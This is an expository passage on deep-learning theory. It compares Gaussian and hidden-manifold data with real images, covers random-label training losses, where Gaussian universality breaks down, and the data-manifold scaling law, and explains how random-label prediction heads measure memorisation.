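To compare the hidden manifold model with real images, Goldt and colleagues also trained two-layer networks of several widths to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones. The wider networks went through a plateau like the one described earlier for teacher-student training, at about the error of a network with one hidden unit. Students trained on data from the hidden manifold model also went through such a plateau.

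In another experiment, Gaussian inputs were a poor substitute for natural images. The researchers trained 100 networks for one pass through each dataset and recorded how often each training example was classified correctly. Some CIFAR-10 images were easy, classified correctly in almost every run, and others were hard, classified correctly in almost none. Data from the hidden manifold model showed the same pattern, but independent Gaussian inputs labelled by a teacher did not. With random labels, the easy and hard examples disappeared from every dataset, and the results for CIFAR-10 images and Gaussian inputs were much the same after accounting for differences in training accuracy.

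### Why the inputs matter less with random labels

For a linear model trained with the squared loss, a short calculation explains why random labels make the inputs less important. By the earlier dimension count, the lists of n outputs that a model with p weights can produce have only p dimensions. A random list of labels has, on average, a share p/n of its squared length in those dimensions, whichever they are. If n is greater than p and the labels are 1 or −1, the lowest average loss per example is therefore

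½ · (1 − p/n).

With twice as many examples as weights, the loss is 0.25, half that of a model that always outputs zero. This holds whether the inputs are photographs or noise, as long as none of the p input coordinates is redundant.

Gerace, Krzakala and colleagues (2022), in *Gaussian Universality of Perceptrons with Random Labels*, extended this to other convex losses, such as the hinge loss, for which there is no such simple calculation. They modelled the inputs as a mixture of Gaussian clouds, since real images often form clusters. If all the clouds have the same covariance, the lowest training loss in the limit of large n and p equals that of a single Gaussian cloud with that covariance. The positions of the clouds don't matter, because a random label is equally likely to be 1 or −1 in each cloud. Without a penalty on the weights, the covariance doesn't matter either, because the model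 can undo any stretching of the inputs by shrinking its weights.

Gerace and colleagues tested this on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), after passing the images through fixed feature maps. The training losses were almost indistinguishable from the Gaussian predictions for both the squared and the hinge loss. They used feature maps partly because some pixels in raw images are always zero, so the number of pixels overstates the number of useful weights.

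The equivalence can fail even with random labels. Gerace and colleagues built two clouds of points with 900 coordinates, each varying strongly in directions where the other barely did. With a penalty on the weights, the training loss differed slightly from that of a single cloud with the same overall covariance. The theorems also cover only convex training problems, which include networks in the lazy regime but not networks that learn their features. Since random labels leave nothing to predict, agreement in training loss gives no information about errors on new inputs.

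### When a rule exposes the difference

Labels that follow a rule can depend on features of the data that are lost when the data is replaced with Gaussian data. Mai and Liao (2024), in *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures*, studied inputs built from many independent factors, only a few of which are related to the class. If those few are normally distributed within each class, replacing all the data with Gaussian data does not change the training and test errors in the limit of large n and d0. Otherwise, the errors can depend on more than the means and covariances.

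An example with a single factor shows why. Suppose the factor equals 1.5 times the label (1 or −1) plus noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and we predict the label from the factor's sign. If the noise is Gaussian, the prediction is wrong 6.7% of the time. If the noise is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the prediction is never wrong, although the means and variances are the same.

The squared loss is the best choice for classifying high-dimensional Gaussian mixtures, but Mai and Liao show that this is not true in general for their non-Gaussian data. A researcher who used Gaussian data to choose a loss function could therefore choose the wrong one.

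Gaussian inputs don't guarantee the equivalence either, because a network's hidden units can turn them into non-Gaussian features. In *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied random-feature networks in which the numbers of examples and hidden units both grow in proportion to d0². They compared labels from a polynomial that depends on a single input direction with labels from one whose random coefficients are spread over all directions. The Gaussian replacement gives the same predicted errors for both.

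Those predictions were correct for the spread-out polynomial. For the single-direction polynomial, they failed whenever the training loss or the test loss was not the squared loss. The label (z² − 1)/√2, where z is the input's coordinate along the special direction, has mean 0 and variance 1, but it is positive for only 32% of inputs, whereas a Gaussian variable with the same mean and variance is positive half the time. This difference doesn't affect squared error, which depends only on means and covariances, but it does affect the number of wrong signs. Wen and colleagues corrected the theory by keeping the special direction unchanged and replacing only the rest with Gaussian variables.

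Earlier theorems established the equivalence for random features when the numbers of examples and hidden units grow only in proportion to d0. The equivalence can therefore hold for a given network and inputs with little data but fail with more.

### Training that never reaches zero loss

In an appendix to their study of activation regions, Karhadkar and colleagues also trained networks on real images, using different network widths and MNIST subsets of different sizes, with 100 random starts for each combination. They recorded how often the Jacobian had full rank at the start and how often gradient descent brought the loss to 0.01 or less within 1,000 epochs.

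This experiment used the images' class labels instead of the synthetic test's teacher, random and polynomial labels, and it did not search activation regions for exact fits. Class labels are easier to fit, so a successful run is weak evidence about how many arbitrary labels a network could store. At the expected threshold of one hidden weight per image, fitting 7,840 images would take a width of 10. That estimate is too low because some pixels are always zero, and the weights attached to them can't change any training output.

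The loss was also cross-entropy, which never reaches zero with finite weights because the network always gives the wrong classes some probability. A loss of 0.01 corresponds to a probability of about 99% for the correct class. With the squared loss, any critical point in a region of full rank is an exact fit, but with cross-entropy such a region has no critical points, because the errors in the predicted probabilities never vanish. Gradient descent can then keep lowering the loss by making the weights larger. The rank test is still useful for ruling out bad minima, but we have to ask whether the loss in a region reaches a chosen value instead of whether the region contains an exact fit.

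### Rules that nobody wrote down

With natural data, nobody knows the teacher, but it may be possible to measure how complicated its rule is. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, proposed that the important quantity is d, the number of dimensions in which the data vary after the network has processed them. Their argument extends the earlier calculation for a parabola. Divide a d-dimensional region into small cells of side s, which takes about 1/s^d cells, and fit a flat piece in each. The error in each cell is proportional to s², so the squared error is proportional to s⁴. If the number of cells grows in proportion to the number of weights N, the loss falls as

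N^(−α), with α = 4/d.

For the parabola, d = 1 and the squared error did fall as the fourth power of the number of pieces. Halving the loss takes twice as many weights when d = 4 and 16 times as many when d = 16.

Sharma and Kaplan tested this with random teachers that used between 2 and 19 inputs. They trained students of many sizes on a constant stream of new examples, measured α from the losses, and estimated d separately from distances between the students' final hidden activations. The estimate compares each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the second-nearest is more than twice as far away as the nearest for a fraction 1/2^d of points, which is half of them on a line and a quarter on a plane. The measured values of 4/α were close to the estimates of d.

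Sharma and Kaplan also found a predictable exception. When the teacher's output was the sum of a function of three inputs and a function of six different inputs, the measured d was close to the sum of the two functions' dimensions. But α depended only on the larger dimension, because the student could learn the functions separately. They therefore treat 4/d as a lower limit on α for rules with special structure.

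The formula's agreement with results on natural data was mixed. Small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 matched it well, though even the smallest had some gap between training and test loss, which the theory does not account for. The trends on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and photographs of house numbers were less clear. For GPT language models, earlier measurements gave α ≈ 0.076, so 4/α is about 53, but the estimated d was at least 90.

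The exponent α = 0.076 is consistent with the lower limit of 4/90, but the limit is a poor forecast of it. Extrapolating with α = 0.076, we would need about 9,000 times as many weights to halve the loss, compared with about six million times as many if the exponent were 4/90. The estimate of d is also unreliable above about 20 and usually too low, so the true discrepancy could be larger. Teacher experiments support the explanation for why the loss follows a power law, but they don't provide the exponent for language.

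### Random labels during ordinary training

Training a whole network on random labels measures how much it can store when there is nothing else to learn. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) instead gave each training image a fixed random label in addition to its true one. An extra output layer, the random-label head, learns to predict the random label from the network's internal features. The random labels train only this head, so the rest of the network learns from the true labels as usual.

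A vision transformer was trained on ImageNet with 100,000 possible random labels, so about 13 images shared each one. By the end, the head predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly. Its accuracy began to rise slightly before training and test accuracy separated, around epoch 20. Heads attached after the first layer had nearly 0% accuracy, while those attached to later layers had high accuracy.

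Low accuracy after the first layer means that a single output layer can't tell the images apart from the information there, though that information may still include the details of individual images. In a control experiment, Becker and colleagues froze the network at different points in training and trained a new head each time. The head failed on a network with random weights, so the later success depended on features that the network had learned.

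The score also depends on the head's size. On CIFAR-100, a small head fitted the random labels only when the dataset was small, while a large one fitted them all. The score therefore measures how easily a head of a given size can separate individual images, and only indirectly how much the network has memorised. Becker and colleagues describe it as an approximation to Rademacher complexity, but that quantity depends only on the architecture and inputs, whereas the head's score changes as the network learns.

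It also differs from memorisation as defined earlier. Feldman and Zhang estimated memorisation by comparing predictions for an image with and without that image in the training set. Across CIFAR-100 images, the correlation between their scores and the head's accuracy was only 0.08.

### Reducing memorisation can help or harm

To discourage memorisation, Becker and colleagues then penalised the rest of the network whenever the head predicted a random label correctly. On ImageNet, the best penalty lowered training accuracy but raised test accuracy from about 67.0% to 68.5%. When they gave the images new random labels in every epoch, so that the head had nothing to memorise, the same penalty brought no improvement.

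On CIFAR-100, a convolutional network still fitted nearly all the training labels under the penalty, but its test accuracy fell. A vision transformer had the same problem, so the difference from ImageNet seems to come from the dataset and not the architecture. Becker and colleagues suggest that ImageNet has enough examples of most classes for the network to learn shared features, whereas features shared by only a few examples may be accidental. A new image might then be easier to recognise from its resemblance to one memorised image than from shared features.

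Several further experiments support this explanation:

- With smaller portions of ImageNet, the penalty no longer improved test accuracy, although the networks memorised more.
- In a version of ImageNet with very uneven class sizes, networks trained with the penalty failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 images.
- With deliberately wrong labels added to ImageNet, the penalty substantially improved test accuracy.

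Part of the penalty's harm on CIFAR-100 arises because some test images are near-copies of training images, so memorising the training images directly helps on the test. The penalty did less harm on a version of the dataset with those copies replaced.

The penalty can also move memorisation to other layers instead of removing it. When Becker and colleagues applied it to the last layer of the ImageNet transformer, random-label accuracy fell there but rose in layers 2 to 6. Applying it to every layer suppressed random-label accuracy throughout but did not improve test accuracy.

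### Three common inferences

A trend across many network sizes is a better guide to how a larger network will behave than a result at one size. The loss of GPT models followed a power law over at least five orders of magnitude in the number of weights, so extending a measured trend within the same family of models can work. But trends can also stop, as Sharma and Kaplan's power laws did in larger students, apparently because training could no longer reduce the loss, and on small image datasets because of overfitting. The Gaussian equivalence results are little help in predicting how larger networks behave, because they cover networks with few hidden units or with fixed features, and a large network usually has neither.

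Extending results from Gaussian inputs to images or text is reasonable for the training loss of a linear or lazy model on random labels, where Gaussian predictions matched three image datasets. It is much riskier when the labels follow a rule, because the error can then depend on details that means and covariances leave out. Text needs its own tests. When Becker and colleagues trained a language model to classify questions by topic, random-label accuracy peaked at layer 7 of 12 and then fell, whereas in the image transformer the later layers scored high.

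**Random-label scores and test accuracy.** Lowering the random-label score improved test accuracy on ImageNet but reduced it on CIFAR-100, so the direction of the effect depends on the data. A score from training the whole network on random labels predicts test accuracy no better. Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks fitted random labels almost equally well but differed widely in test accuracy when trained on true labels. The gap between true-label and random-label capacity is more informative, but measuring it also requires training on the true labels.
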